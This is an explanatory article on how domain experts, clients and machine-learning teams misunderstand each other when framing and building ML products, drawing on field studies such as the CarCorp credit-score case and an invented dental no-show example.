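# How domain experts and engineers misunderstand each other when building machine-learning products, and what helps

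## The people who build a machine-learning product and the studies of how they work together

A machine-learning product is software that people use, with at least one part that learned its behaviour from data. Examples include spam filters and programs that rank loan applications or suggest a diagnosis from a scan. Building one usually takes people who know the problem (clinicians, lenders, teachers, business analysts) and people who know the technology (data scientists and software engineers). The two groups have different training and often use different words for the same thing, and neither can easily check what the other tells it. Researchers have studied how such groups work together since the 1980s, when the programs they built followed hand-written rules instead of learning from data.

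### Who does what

In an invented example, a chain of twelve dental clinics loses about one appointment in ten to no-shows. Its operations director wants software that gives each clinic a daily list of the patients most likely to miss the next day's appointments, so that someone can phone them.

The director is the client, the person who asks for the product and judges it. She knows what an empty chair costs, decides whether to spend the money, and gives the team the goal of reducing missed appointments. In other projects, the client is a department or another company.

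A domain expert is someone with professional knowledge of the field in which the product will operate. Here it is a practice manager with fifteen years behind a front desk. She knows that patients in pain nearly always come. She also knows that some receptionists enter a missed appointment as a cancellation, so that a patient they like escapes the fee. She has little formal say in the project, but the others need her to tell them what the records mean, and she will probably mention the business with the fee only if somebody asks the right question. (Clients are sometimes domain experts too. This director came from a hotel company and is not.)

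The product manager turns the director's goal into requirements for the software, such as how many names to show, on which screen and by what hour, and decides what the team builds first. The data scientist prepares the booking records, then builds and tests the part that makes the predictions. She chooses which records to trust and which statistical method to use, and hands the result to the software engineer. He builds and runs everything around it, including the link to the booking system, the receptionists' screen and the alarm that goes off when the list fails to arrive. These three make up the AI team. The end user is the receptionist who makes the phone calls. He knows within a week or two whether the list is any good, and he can ignore it, but nobody in the chain is required to ask his opinion.

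The model is the learned part of the product, which turns an input (here the day, the hour, the treatment and the patient's past attendance) into a prediction, a score or a text. The target variable is the measurable quantity that the data scientist trains the model to predict, in this case whether the patient misses the appointment. A label is the answer attached to one example in the data, here "came" or "missed" for each past booking. The receptionists' kindness therefore makes some labels wrong, and a model trained on them will treat some of the patients who miss the most appointments as people who cancel.

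Precision and recall measure how well the model predicts missed appointments. Suppose the clinics have 1,000 appointments next week and patients will miss 100 of them. The model flags 150 appointments, including 60 that patients will miss. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, 60 out of 150, or 40%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the model flags, 60 out of 100, or 60%. Flagging more appointments generally raises recall and lowers precision. The receptionist notices the low precision because it means making 90 unnecessary calls, while the director, who counts missed appointments, cares more about recall.

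Real organizations rarely divide the roles this neatly. *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (Piorkowski, Park and colleagues, 2021) found that a typical project at IBM involved two teams. The AI team consisted of data scientists and "strategic consultants", who guided the project and kept the two sides talking. The client's team had the domain experts and business managers, but also its own software developers and data scientists, who would maintain the model after the AI team left. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou, Lewis and Kästner, 2021) charts the structure of 28 organizations and found no overall pattern. In one, a single eight-person team built a health product for a government client, and its only data scientist felt somewhat isolated. In another, a small team was making a quality-control tool for its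 own production process and had handed the model to four data scientists at a different company. The order of work also varied, with 13 organizations starting from the model and building a product around it later, 13 starting from the product, and two doing both at once.

Power also varies, and the person with the technical knowledge often has less of it. Several of the data scientists interviewed for *Orienting, Framing, Bridging, Magic, and Counseling* (Kross and Guo, 2021) worked for senior professors or executives who paid for the analysis. They said they had to build up goodwill with such clients before they could say no to them.

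### Why a learned component strains the cooperation

Software teams normally avoid having to understand each other by splitting the system into components. They agree on what each component takes in and gives back (its interface), then work mostly separately until they put the components together. Nahar and her co-authors describe this as an ideal that ordinary projects only approximate, since interfaces are rarely complete and requirements change along the way. Machine-learning projects fall much further short of it.

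One problem is that nobody can fully specify the model's behaviour. If the dental chain also wants a text message to go out 24 hours before each appointment, the product manager can write that in a sentence, and the engineer can test whether the message went out. They can't do the same for the list of likely absentees, because nobody can state the right answer for each patient. If someone could, the chain would not need a model. The team can agree on a statistical target, say 60% recall with no more than 150 calls a week, but that doesn't specify what the model does with a newly opened clinic or during a flu outbreak. In practice, the examples in the data determine much of the model's behaviour, so the person who understands them is helping to write the specification, whether or not anyone has told her so.

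Developers also can't know how good a model will be before they build it. Piorkowski and colleagues treat this as a well-established difficulty in the field, where developers rely on experience to forecast whether a model will satisfy the client. Clients who have bought ordinary software expect a date and a promised level of performance. A data scientist can't honestly offer either at the outset, which may look to the client like evasion or incompetence.

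In most of the organizations that Nahar and Lewis studied, the team building the model was not the team that collected, owned and understood the data. The dental chain's bookings, for example, might sit in a system that an outside supplier runs. If the supplier changes the code for a late cancellation, the list suddenly gets worse even though the AI team has changed nothing. The supplier never agreed to be part of a machine-learning project and has its own priorities.

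Many newer products start from a language model, a model trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to instructions (prompts). A team then depends somewhat less on its own data, at least early on, because it can get plausible output before collecting any examples. But specifying what the product should do becomes even harder. A team can look up whether someone missed an appointment, but no record shows whether advice to a teacher was good, and two experts may disagree about it. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which the model behaves unpredictably, the criteria for judging it change during the project, and the team has to negotiate for the experts' time.

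### Knowledge engineers and what they left out

The engineers who built the expert systems of the 1980s also worked with domain experts. These programs were meant to apply a specialist's knowledge to problems such as medical diagnosis, and they held that knowledge as formal rules, typically of the form "if these findings are present, suspect this disease". A knowledge engineer had to get the rules from the specialist. *Panel on Knowledge Engineering* (1989) presents this job as the art of acquiring experts' knowledge, representing it in a program, and using it to construct and explain lines of reasoning. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared the high hopes for these systems with case studies of actual projects and warned of "unrealistic expectations about the state of the art".

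The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did extended fieldwork among these engineers. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), she argued that they left much of what they did out of their descriptions of their "work", and were just as selective about the work of the experts they studied. Their programs therefore captured only part of the experts' practice and failed in real situations. The engineers called this failure falling off the "knowledge cliff" and regarded it as a purely technical problem. Forsythe thought their unspoken assumptions were part of the cause.

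*Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student essay by Roy for a course on the history of computing, summarizes her observations of how the omissions arose. It is a secondary source, so it warrants some caution. The engineers, often graduate students, interviewed an expert face to face and translated what they heard into rules. They did not watch the expert at work, so they recorded what experts believed they did. Most systems drew on one expert, whom the engineers took to represent the whole field. The engineers also missed tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it, and knowledge that lay in the organization around the expert rather than in the expert's head. For example, if an interviewer asked the practice manager in the dental chain how she predicts a missed appointment, she would talk about patients and leave out the habit with the cancellation code, which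 an observer might notice in a morning at the desk.

Fleck responded to Forsythe's account in *Knowing Engineers?*, and Forsythe replied. Roy argues instead that the notation narrowed the engineers' view, because people who have to produce formal rules come to think of knowledge as rules, and that researchers elsewhere in artificial intelligence were already discussing what such representations leave out. If the notation was to blame, machine learning should have removed much of the problem, since a model trained on examples doesn't need an expert to state any rules. But if the problem came from the engineers' idea of what counts as work, the omissions should turn up again in the data and the labels. The dental example suggests how some of them could. Both explanations may well be partly right, and fieldwork among system builders can't separate them by itself, because the engineers Forsythe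 watched had both the notation and the assumptions.

Forsythe also wrote for engineers. In an engineering journal, she and the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan described the pitfalls of acquiring experts' knowledge and suggested ways to avoid them (Forsythe and Buchanan (1989), in *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems*). Some in the field later gave up the idea of transferring knowledge out of an expert and spoke instead of working with the expert to build a model of it.

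### The later studies

Most of what researchers know about cooperation on machine-learning products comes from a small number of qualitative studies. The researchers who observed this work most closely joined a team themselves. Samir Passi worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company for six months, and two papers draw on what he saw there. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) examines how colleagues came to believe or doubt a model's results, and *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) examines how a business goal became a prediction task. Eight years later, Szymanski joined a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. For the study she wrote with colleagues, she sat in on the team's daily meetings and read its messages.

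For *How Data Scientists Work Together With Domain Experts in Scientific Collaborations*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2019) also used interviews, asking both sides of biomedical research projects what had gone wrong between them. For *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) instead analysed recorded talks and conversations from an online community of people who put models into everyday operation.

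| Study | Year of data | Method | Whom the researchers heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passi and Jackson; Passi and Barocas | June to November 2017 | Six months' fieldwork in one company, 50+ interviews | Data scientists, project and product managers, business analysts, executives |
| Mao and colleagues | Summer 2017 | Interviews about 26 research projects | 16 data scientists, 6 biomedical scientists |
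| Piorkowski and colleagues | Not stated; published 2021 | Ten interview sessions, some about slides and documents | 3 data scientists and 1 strategy consultant, all at IBM |
| Kross and Guo | Not stated; published 2021 | Interviews of 1 to 1.5 hours | 10 data scientists, half in industry, half in academia |
| Nahar and Lewis | Not stated; published 2021 | Interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, compared with earlier papers | 45 people in 28 organizations, mostly builders |
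| Mailach and Siegmund | April 2020 to May 2022 | Analysis of 73 recorded talks, 66 hours | Mostly managers and team leaders |
| Szymanski and colleagues | June to August 2025 | 12 weeks' fieldwork (70.8 hours observed), interviews | 3 developers, the client's representative, teaching experts |

Mailach and Siegmund's paper dates from 2023 and its newest recording from May 2022, although the paper reached a public preprint server only in July 2026. Every row except the last therefore describes work done before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

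Passi's two papers almost certainly draw on the same fieldwork at one company, though they use different names. Passi and Jackson call the firm "DeepNetwork", Passi and Barocas call it "DataVector", and the director of data science is "Martin" in one paper and "Cliff" in the other. But both papers report the same months, a team of eight to eleven people, 50-odd interviews, 400-odd pages of notes and 100-odd photographs, and both discuss a project on car loans for people with poor credit. Findings that appear in both papers therefore shouldn't be counted as independent confirmation.

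A more serious weakness is that nearly all the people studied build models or manage those who do. Of the 45 people in the largest interview study, 23 worked mainly on machine learning and nine on software engineering. Two were domain experts and none were clients, an omission that Nahar and Lewis acknowledge. Piorkowski and colleagues spoke only to the AI team and left the "other side" to later research. Kross and Guo interviewed no clients and note that they can report only what data scientists think their clients need. In the recorded talks, about 59% of the speakers were managers or leaders, and domain experts are not one of the speaker categories.

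Each study that included domain experts or clients has a limitation. Mao and colleagues' six biomedical scientists are the best sample of domain experts from before 2023, but four of them also managed their projects and a fifth was also a data scientist, so only one was purely a domain expert. Passi interviewed clients, the business analysts who had asked for models, but they knew him as a member of the data science team. Passi and Jackson report that business staff hesitated to point out the team's mistakes and sometimes said things like "your team did its best", so Passi had to remind them that this was a research interview and promise not to pass their criticism on. Szymanski and colleagues interviewed experts from the same university as the developers, and some of these experts said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial firm. The observation also ended before any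 lecturer was using the chatbot in earnest. End users hardly appear in any of these studies.

All this tilts the record toward the data scientists' view. A data scientist's complaint that a client had unrealistic expectations is good evidence of how the project felt to the data scientist, but the client might describe the same meetings as a series of plain questions that nobody would answer. It seems reasonable to give more weight to what data scientists say about their own conduct (what they explained, how long it took, what they gave up on) than to what they say the other side failed to understand.

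Each sample also has more specific limits. The four IBM employees came from one department that handed every finished model to another team, so their accounts are unusually useful for understanding handovers but perhaps less so for long partnerships. Kross and Guo's data scientists were all in North America and mostly analysed data to inform decisions; the study did not cover people who build machine-learning systems, so its findings apply to machine-learning products only by analogy. Mao and colleagues studied scientific research, which aimed at discovery rather than a product for everyday use, and some of it took place in large open competitions. In several of the 28 organizations, Nahar and her co-authors could reach only one person. They sent a full draft to their interviewees, and the ten who answered broadly agreed with it, though people who disagreed may have been less inclined to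 reply.

The recorded talks are limited in other ways, because speakers chose what to tell an audience of their peers, often passed on stories from former employers or colleagues, and could not answer follow-up questions. About 15% of the companies in the sample provided machine-learning platforms, and their staff had some reason to emphasize problems that a platform might solve. Mailach and Siegmund take the overlap between their results and those of Nahar and her co-authors as support for both. This is reasonable to a point, since leaders and developers see a project from different positions, but both groups are on the side that builds the product.

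None of the studies in the table can show how common a problem is, and Mailach and Siegmund explicitly decline to treat the number of mentions as a measure of severity. None of the studies compared teams that tried a remedy with teams that did not. They are good at showing how a misunderstanding arises inside a project, but they offer at most suggestive evidence about what would have prevented it.

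Research on language-model products has so far only partly corrected the imbalance. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) interviewed five practitioners working on products such as banking chatbots and summaries of call-centre conversations, but all five were builders (data scientists, engineers, product managers and AI researchers). The user study for *LLARS* (2026), a shared workspace in which experts and developers write prompts and judge the results together, unusually included more domain experts than developers, six to three. Its interviewees worked in or around research on online counselling and were commenting on a tool they had been using, so their praise is weak evidence about how such teams manage without one.

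## Turning a client's goal into something a model can predict

The director of the dental chain wants fewer missed appointments, but to train a model, the data scientist needs a target variable that the booking records contain for thousands of past cases. The obvious choice, "patient marked as missed", omits patients who cancel at eight in the morning. Receptionists record those as cancellations, although the chair is left just as empty. Whether the daily list should cover such patients depends on what the director wants the phone calls to achieve, what the practice manager knows about the codes, and what the data scientist can get out of the booking system, so none of them can decide alone.

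Often there is no data on what the client cares about, so the team has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Passi and Barocas give the example of an employer who wants software to find "good" applicants. The company has sales figures but no measure of goodness, so the task becomes predicting each applicant's sales. This overlooks applicants who would sell little but keep the team together, even though nobody decided that such people don't matter.

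The most widely used description of this step comes from CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, which a group of companies drew up in the late 1990s. *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000) divides a project into six phases, the first of which is "business understanding". In this phase, the analyst finds out what the customer wants to accomplish, then converts it into a technical goal. The guide warns that an analyst who neglects this phase may produce "the right answers to the wrong questions". In its example, the business goal is to increase catalogue sales to existing customers, and the technical goal is to predict how many widgets a customer will buy, given three years of purchases, the customer's age, salary and city, and the price.

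Their own example shows how easily that happens. A model that predicts purchases well will pick out the people who were going to buy widgets anyway, so sending them a catalogue may not increase sales at all. Passi and Barocas object that the guide leaves the "conversion" almost entirely unexplained. They describe it as a negotiated translation whose result depends on the judgement of the people involved and on the data and methods they happen to have. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, since Chapman and colleagues expected teams to move back and forth between phases and sometimes to redefine the problem. For instance, if a warning that a customer is leaving comes too late to act on, they suggested predicting whether the customer will give up a product. But the guide doesn't explain how people arrive at such a change or what they give up by making it.

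### From "lead quality" to a credit score above 500

Passi and Barocas followed one of these negotiations until it failed in 2017. CarCorp (a pseudonym), a subsidiary of the e-commerce company where Passi was working, collects the details of people who need a car loan but have credit scores of about 300 to 600, or hardly any credit history. It sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to use data science to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

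The business staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and from there they settled on "financeability", the chance that the person could get a loan for the car.

But dealers approve loans in different ways, so one may finance a person another turns down. The teams therefore decided to predict which dealer was most likely to finance each lead, which made the problem one of matching people to dealers. They needed records of dealers' past decisions to do this. CarCorp had handled close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, and dealers had little to gain by doing so. The data scientists said matching was impossible without these records and told the business side to invest in collecting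 them. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they already had.

They turned to credit scores because Ron, a business analyst, described how two people could have the same age, income and housing payment, yet a dealer could finance only one of them because their credit scores were far apart. US law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, which people had no reason to give to a company that didn't lend. But it did have approximate score ranges, from business partners and lending agencies, for about 10% of its leads, or roughly 100,000 people. (This implies about a million leads in total, which is presumably only part of the company's records.) Adding the ranges to the other data improved its predictions of financeability. The analysts had struggled to predict the ranges for everyone else with ordinary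 statistics and hoped machine learning would succeed.

The plan had a flaw that better software could not have fixed. The credit ranges helped because they contained information that the other fields lacked. A score predicted from those other fields adds no new information, and a model given identical details for Ron's two people has to give them identical scores. Predicted scores might still have been of some use, since CarCorp had more score ranges than loan approvals to learn from, but they could not supply the extra information that had made real scores attractive.

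The last change was partly for convenience. Partners had divided the scores into different ranges, so that one used 476–525 where another used 451–500, and the data scientist, Alex, could not use overlapping ranges as categories. Then the analysts pointed out that, according to market research and some word of mouth, a score over 500 greatly improved a person's chance of getting a loan. Alex could now treat the matching problem as a classification problem with only two categories, above 500 and below.

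Many leads fell in the range 476–525, which straddles the threshold. Alex tried several ways of separating them, but the accuracy was at best slightly better than a coin flip. Adding free tax data by postcode didn't help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but Alex said he couldn't tell whether it would improve the predictions without having it, and the description on the website didn't convince him. The project stopped about two months later.

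Alex blamed the data. Ron thought the business team had perhaps expected "magic", and that the real trouble was the kind of people CarCorp dealt with. People with good credit are much alike, he said, but bad credit has thousands of causes, such as gambling, divorce or past unstable income, that don't appear in the records. He believed a model could tell a score of 750 from one of 450, but CarCorp needed to tell poor scores from slightly less poor ones. Both explanations may be correct, but they explain why it was hard to predict whether a person's score was above or below 500, which nobody had asked for at the start. By November, months after work had stopped, Ron was describing the failure entirely in terms of the final version of the problem.

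Even with a perfect model, CarCorp would have known who scored above 500 but not which dealer to send them to, because the threshold is the same for every dealer. Passi and Barocas also point out that under the matching version, each borrower had at least some chance of being passed to a dealer, while under the threshold version, people below 500 might never reach one, even though some dealers may have financed such people before. But matching would have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, and the threshold might have brought dealers customers of a kind they had previously turned away. The teams did not explicitly debate either possibility.

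The researchers who studied CarCorp chose this case because the reformulation was unusually easy to see, though they saw similar things in other projects. Later interviews suggest that it happens elsewhere too. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues spoke to 15 data scientists in education and healthcare in late 2023. They classed CarCorp's change of target as "swapping", one of five strategies they identified. The others were copying a target from an earlier project, combining several outcomes into one, using a readily available measure and checking it against a better one that is rarely available, and adjusting a definition bit by bit. One data scientist and a vet went through 20 to 30 rounds of adjustment to define a single animal disease in the records.

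These data scientists were often stricter about accuracy than about whether they were predicting the right thing. Several had a fixed minimum for predictive performance, but how imperfect a target they would accept depended on the stakes and on how well they could compensate elsewhere. One had meant to predict heart complications in diabetes, found them too hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. Kidney function was so closely related to the measurements already in the data that it was unclear whether the model was predicting anything or just restating its inputs. The data scientist accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic.

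Another project in the same study failed in a more worrying way. A team was building a model to flag patients in a general clinic who might have coeliac disease, and an early version predicted test results with good accuracy. The data scientist then realized that the patients with test results were those who had already looked ill to a doctor, whereas the product was meant for everyone who came in. The team could not find a way round this and gave up. Poor accuracy had made the trouble obvious at CarCorp, but this team noticed the problem only because someone asked which patients were in the data. Teams that don't ask will presumably launch such products, so their projects won't appear in a study as abandoned.

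### What the client has already decided

A data scientist seldom starts with an open question. The ten whom Kross and Guo interviewed talked of "parachuting in" to projects whose limits other people had already set. From their accounts, the researchers put together six stages of working with a client:

1. Groundwork: the data scientist earns the client's trust, usually before there is a project.
2. Orienting: she finds out what the client has already decided.
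3. Problem framing: the two work out what the client actually needs.
4. Bridging the gap: each teaches the other enough to have that conversation, usually while they are framing the problem.
5. "Magic": she does the technical work. Half the interviewees reported, without prompting, that clients saw it this way.
6. Counselling: she presents the results and helps the client come to terms with them, after which the two may go back to framing.

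How much there is left to frame depends on when she arrives.

| When the client calls | What the client has already fixed | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| At the very start | Ideally nothing, though often a few constraints | The question, the study design and the data to collect |
| With a technique in mind | The method, such as deep learning to detect cancer cells | Whether a simpler method would do |
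| With a data set in mind | What the data cover, such as years of logs from fitness trackers | Which questions they can answer |
| Wanting one particular number | The output, such as a hospital's readmission rate | What counts as a readmission, and why the client wants to know |
| After trying and failing alone | The question and usually the data | The time the work needs, which a frustrated client tends to underestimate |

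CarCorp started mostly from a data set. Its goal was still vague when the data scientists joined, but its records were fixed, and each new definition of a good lead moved closer to something those records could supply.

All ten interviewees tried to find out the reason for a request before starting the analysis. One called this looking for "the question under the question". Another, who works in public health, asks clients what they will do with the result and whether they need a prediction twelve months ahead or only one. She also asks them to describe the tables they would ideally have in their paper. The equivalent at the dental chain would be to sketch tomorrow's call list on paper and ask a receptionist what he would do with it. Such questions take some tact, because a client may hear "why do you want this?" as doubt that she knows her job.

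Counselling clients can affect the choice of target, because a client's disappointment often reopens the question of what to predict. One interviewee had to explain that a finished experiment was confounded, meaning that nobody could separate the effects of two possible causes. The client, who had been excited about the biology, went through "the full seven stages of grief" within the hour. A geneticist with more than 20 years' experience said he still hadn't worked out how to deliver bad news. Kross and Guo describe the balance as being kind without making the results look better than they are. Other interviewees feared that an unhappy client would hire a different data scientist. That fear could also affect the framing, since a data scientist worried about losing a client is safest choosing a target she can predict well, whether or not it is what the client needs. The study doesn't show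 this happening, but its interviewees had an incentive to do it.

### Experts who keep changing the question

In the biomedical projects that Mao and colleagues studied in 2017, the domain experts often changed the question. Of the 26 projects, 22 set out to answer a given question, and 13 of those ended up asking new ones, ten after finding an answer and three without finding one. That count may be too low. The researchers classified a project on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as having kept to its original question, but its data scientist described the question changing. The medical side first asked how to allocate treatment resources, which the data scientists turned into predicting how long patients would live. While the data scientists were still working out how to define mortality and handle missing data, the medical side raised new questions about types of sepsis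 and how severity progresses. The data scientist said "we were lost" about which model to build and which outcome to predict.

Some changes to the question came from the data. A project on opioids started by asking what addiction is, then moved on to overdose, abuse and dependence, depending on what the team could establish from the records. Other changes came from differences in professional training. Biomedical scientists learn to consider alternative hypotheses, and one complained that data scientists never explained the alternatives when they translated a medical question into a technical one. Data scientists tended to turn everything into a prediction task, for which they have mature methods and a standard way of scoring the result. The same biomedical scientist objected that medical problems rarely have such a clear outcome, and that doctors care more about what they can do for a patient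 than about whether a prediction is accurate.

Mao and colleagues nevertheless think the changes can be good for science. They distinguish agreement about content, meaning which question to ask, from agreement about process, meaning how to work together and tell each other when something changes. In their view, the most productive projects repeatedly abandoned their agreement on content and reached a new one, while their agreement on process grew stronger. A team that settles its question too early may stop looking for a better one, partly because groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows. For example, a project on stress began by asking what stress is and how to measure it, but ended up studying stress related to disease and how to relieve it, which the scientist involved considered a much better question.

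The idea is plausible, but its support is fairly thin. The researchers call the finding preliminary and leave measuring the two kinds of agreement to later work. It also applies only partly to products. A scientist can publish the answer to a different question from the one in the grant proposal, but a dental chain that asked for a call list has limited use for a discovery about why people fear dentists. The distinction itself is probably the useful part for a product team. Changing the question did the most damage when one side didn't know about it, as in the sepsis project. A team can agree on how to announce and discuss such changes without promising never to make any.

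### Starting with the model or with the product

When a model has to fit into working software, it also matters which team defines the problem first. The 28 organizations in the study by Nahar and her co-authors were split almost evenly on this, and both common orders caused trouble.

In the 13 that started with the model, data scientists were often given some data and told to predict something accurately, but were told little about what the prediction was for. The product was then designed around what the model could do. Where a separate team built the product, that team joined late and had little bargaining power. The parts of the product outside the model suffered. In the health product for a government client, for example, users "were kind of happy with the results" but not with how the system looked or worked.

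The 13 that started with the product usually had existing software and wanted to add a learned feature. The typical failure in these projects was that someone made a promise without asking the people who would have to keep it. One project manager wanted to claim that the product would produce no false positives, and the data scientist had to say that this wouldn't work. In the factory quality-control project, the product team decided what data would make sense, and an outside data scientist complained of having "no say on that". Starting with the product didn't guarantee clear instructions either. One team didn't know which domain its model was meant to cover, so it couldn't decide which data to use. Data scientists in this position sometimes bypassed the product team and talked to the client directly.

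Only two organizations developed the model and the product in parallel. They reported fewer problems, and an interviewee at one of them attributed this to including data scientists when negotiating requirements, which let the team reject unrealistic ones early. Two organizations are too few to show that the order made the difference, and they may have been better run in other ways. But Nahar and her co-authors' recommendation to involve data scientists from the beginning, and not to build a model without thinking about the product, doesn't depend on those two alone, because in both of the more common orders one team was making decisions that needed the other's knowledge.

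### When the model is a language model

A team that builds on an existing language model doesn't have to choose a target variable, because another company has already trained the model. It still has to turn a vague goal into something it can check, but it can put this off until it has a working demonstration and someone asks whether the answers are good. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners who build products this way, and describes the qualities they have to assess as specific to the context and often hard to define. "A helpful answer" is hard to define in much the same way as "lead quality" was at CarCorp.

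Proxies can mislead here too. A bank that wants a chatbot to solve customers' problems might count the conversations that end without a transfer to staff, but that count would include customers who gave up. Teams may also notice a bad choice later than before. CarCorp's formulation failed visibly because the model could not predict the target, whereas a language model will produce fluent text for almost any formulation of a task, including a useless one. So far this is more an inference than a finding. The 19 interviewees were researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and marketing staff, so they again included few of the experts and clients who set the goals.

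*No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) tested whether language models can also help people frame problems, and found no evidence that they do. In one version of the method, a model listed the people involved in a situation, suggested others the description had left out, answered from each one's point of view, and sorted their concerns into themes. The models date from March 2025 or earlier and today's are much more capable, so a new test could well come out differently. But even a very capable model couldn't account for the receptionists' habit with the cancellation code unless somebody described it in the prompt.

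### A procedure for framing the problem

Together, the field studies and practitioners' guides suggest five steps. None of the field studies tested the steps as a complete procedure, so the argument for using them is based on the failures they would probably have caught.

**Write down the chain of proxies.** It should run from the client's goal to the exact field in the data, with every link in between. This is harder than it sounds, even for people with technical training. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, gave 37 students, all of whom had taken a machine-learning course, half an hour to discuss an application in groups and describe its prediction task. In the group working on organ transplants, some wrote that the model would decide who *should* receive an organ and others that it would predict who *would* receive one. A model trained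 on past transplants can at best do the latter. (They were students in a classroom exercise, with no surgeon to ask, so professionals may do better.)

The chain should also include what someone will do with the prediction. The DSSG Fellowship's *Scoping Data (for Social Good) Projects*, a guide from a programme that applies data science to social problems, has teams list the actions a project could inform before they look at any data. For the dental chain, the action is a phone call, but the patients most likely to miss an appointment may not be the ones a call would persuade to come.

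**Ask what each link loses.** The domain expert is usually the best person to answer, and the question is concrete enough for someone who knows nothing about models. For CarCorp, the answers might have looked like this:

| Link | What it loses | Data available |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers stay → good leads | Other reasons for leaving, such as price | Not reported |
| Good leads → people who can get a loan | Whether the dealer has the car they want | Few records of approved loans |
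| People who can get a loan → each dealer's approvals | People the dealer would have approved but never saw | Few dealers shared their decisions |
| Each dealer's approvals → credit score | Differences between dealers, and everything else they consider | Approximate ranges for about 10% of leads |
| Credit score → above or below 500 | All differences within each group | Many leads in a range that straddles 500 |

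When the steps are listed together, it is easy to see that the individual dealer was left out along the way. During the project, each change was a sensible response to the latest obstacle, and nobody seems to have compared the last step with the first.

**A team should check that the data exist for every link, and for the right people.** It can find out early whether data are missing, though obtaining them is a separate problem. It should also ask whom the records leave out, the question that exposed the problem with the coeliac model. A small trial helps. Some of the organizers Mao and colleagues interviewed had one or two people try two or three algorithms on a problem before opening a large scientific competition on it. *Five Steps to Scoping AI Projects*, a guide published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, recommends a quick proof of concept when a team can't set reasonable milestones.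 At CarCorp, a trial on only the leads in the 476–525 range would have revealed the main difficulty within days.

A trial won't reveal every fault. Passi and Barocas mention models that use arrests as a stand-in for crime. If the police arrest one group more readily than another, the test data will be skewed in the same way as the training data, and the model will appear accurate no matter how badly it predicts crime.

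**A simple rule may be enough.** In its problem-framing course, Google tells students to check that machine learning is a good approach before they frame the problem in its terms. The dental chain could have receptionists phone everyone who missed their previous appointment. If this rule also led to 150 calls a week and caught 45 of the 100 patients who would not have come, compared with 60 for the model, the model would catch 15 more patients a week, a little more than one per clinic. The director could then decide whether that is worth the cost of building and maintaining the model. CarCorp might have tried something even simpler and sent the leads it already knew to be above 500 to the dealers it was most afraid of losing. That would have covered only a small share of its leads, but it would have tested the assumption behind the whole project, that such leads kept dealers loyal.

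**Teams should name who may reopen the question, and when.** The guides agree that teams should reopen the question if an approach proves infeasible, but this can't happen unless someone has the authority to do it. Chapman and colleagues advised naming the person who judges success wherever the criterion is subjective, and the same person could decide whether to change the target. It should be someone on the client's side who can spend money. The data scientist and a domain expert should be entitled to call for a decision. At CarCorp, the data scientists could ask for dealers' approval records, but only the business side could offer dealers something in return.

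It is easier to agree beforehand on when to hold these reviews than in the middle of a disappointing meeting. A UNICEF scoping page, updated in 2022, has teams ask at the outset what they will do if they lack the right data, when the project is over, and "What if we don't like the results?" A team could hold one review after the first trial and another whenever somebody proposes a new proxy, with the written chain in front of everyone so the client can see which link would change.

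## Agreeing on words and deciding who translates

Writing down the steps that link a client's goal to a field in the data helps only if both sides read the words the same way. At the dental chain, everyone might agree to predict who will miss "the next day's" appointments. On a Friday, the receptionist takes this to mean Monday's, because the clinics close at the weekend. The software engineer may take it to mean Saturday's, in which case Friday's list will be empty. Somebody would notice an empty list within a week, but a misunderstanding about what the model predicts can last for months.

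### Words that seem clear

Misunderstandings over familiar words are hard to catch because people see no reason to ask what the words mean. Nahar and colleagues point out that data scientists may use "performance" to mean how accurate a model's predictions are, while many software engineers associate it with response time. If a product manager passes on a client's request for "better performance", the data scientist may retrain the model while the engineer looks for faster servers. Seventeen of the 45 people Nahar and colleagues interviewed described trouble with terminology, more often between teams but also within teams whose members had different training.

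The word "significant" causes similar trouble. One data scientist interviewed by Kross and Guo had a client who wanted to show that thousands of log entries from fitness trackers were "significant". To a statistician, a result is significant if it would be unlikely to occur by chance when there is no real effect, so the word applies to the result of a test, not to a dataset. The client seems to have meant something closer to "worthwhile". The data scientist assured the client that the data were meaningful, given the years of work behind them, and then began to explain what that meant.

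People can also learn what a term means without seeing how it relates to their job. One of IBM's strategy consultants told Piorkowski and colleagues that he had spent two to three days making three slides to explain precision and recall. The client's team understood the two measures better afterwards, he said, but "that still didn't really resonate with them in terms of business impact".

The slides may have lacked the cost of the model's mistakes because the consultant didn't know it. Precision and recall count mistakes but don't measure what they cost, which usually only the client knows. The dental chain's model would lead to 150 calls a week, 60 of them to patients who would otherwise miss an appointment. Suppose a call takes three minutes and persuades one in three of those 60 patients to turn up. The clinics then spend seven and a half hours a week on the phone to fill 20 chairs, or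 about 23 minutes per chair, which the director can compare with what an empty chair costs her. The data scientist can't do this sum without asking how long a call takes and how often it works, so explaining the measures has to start with questions to the client.

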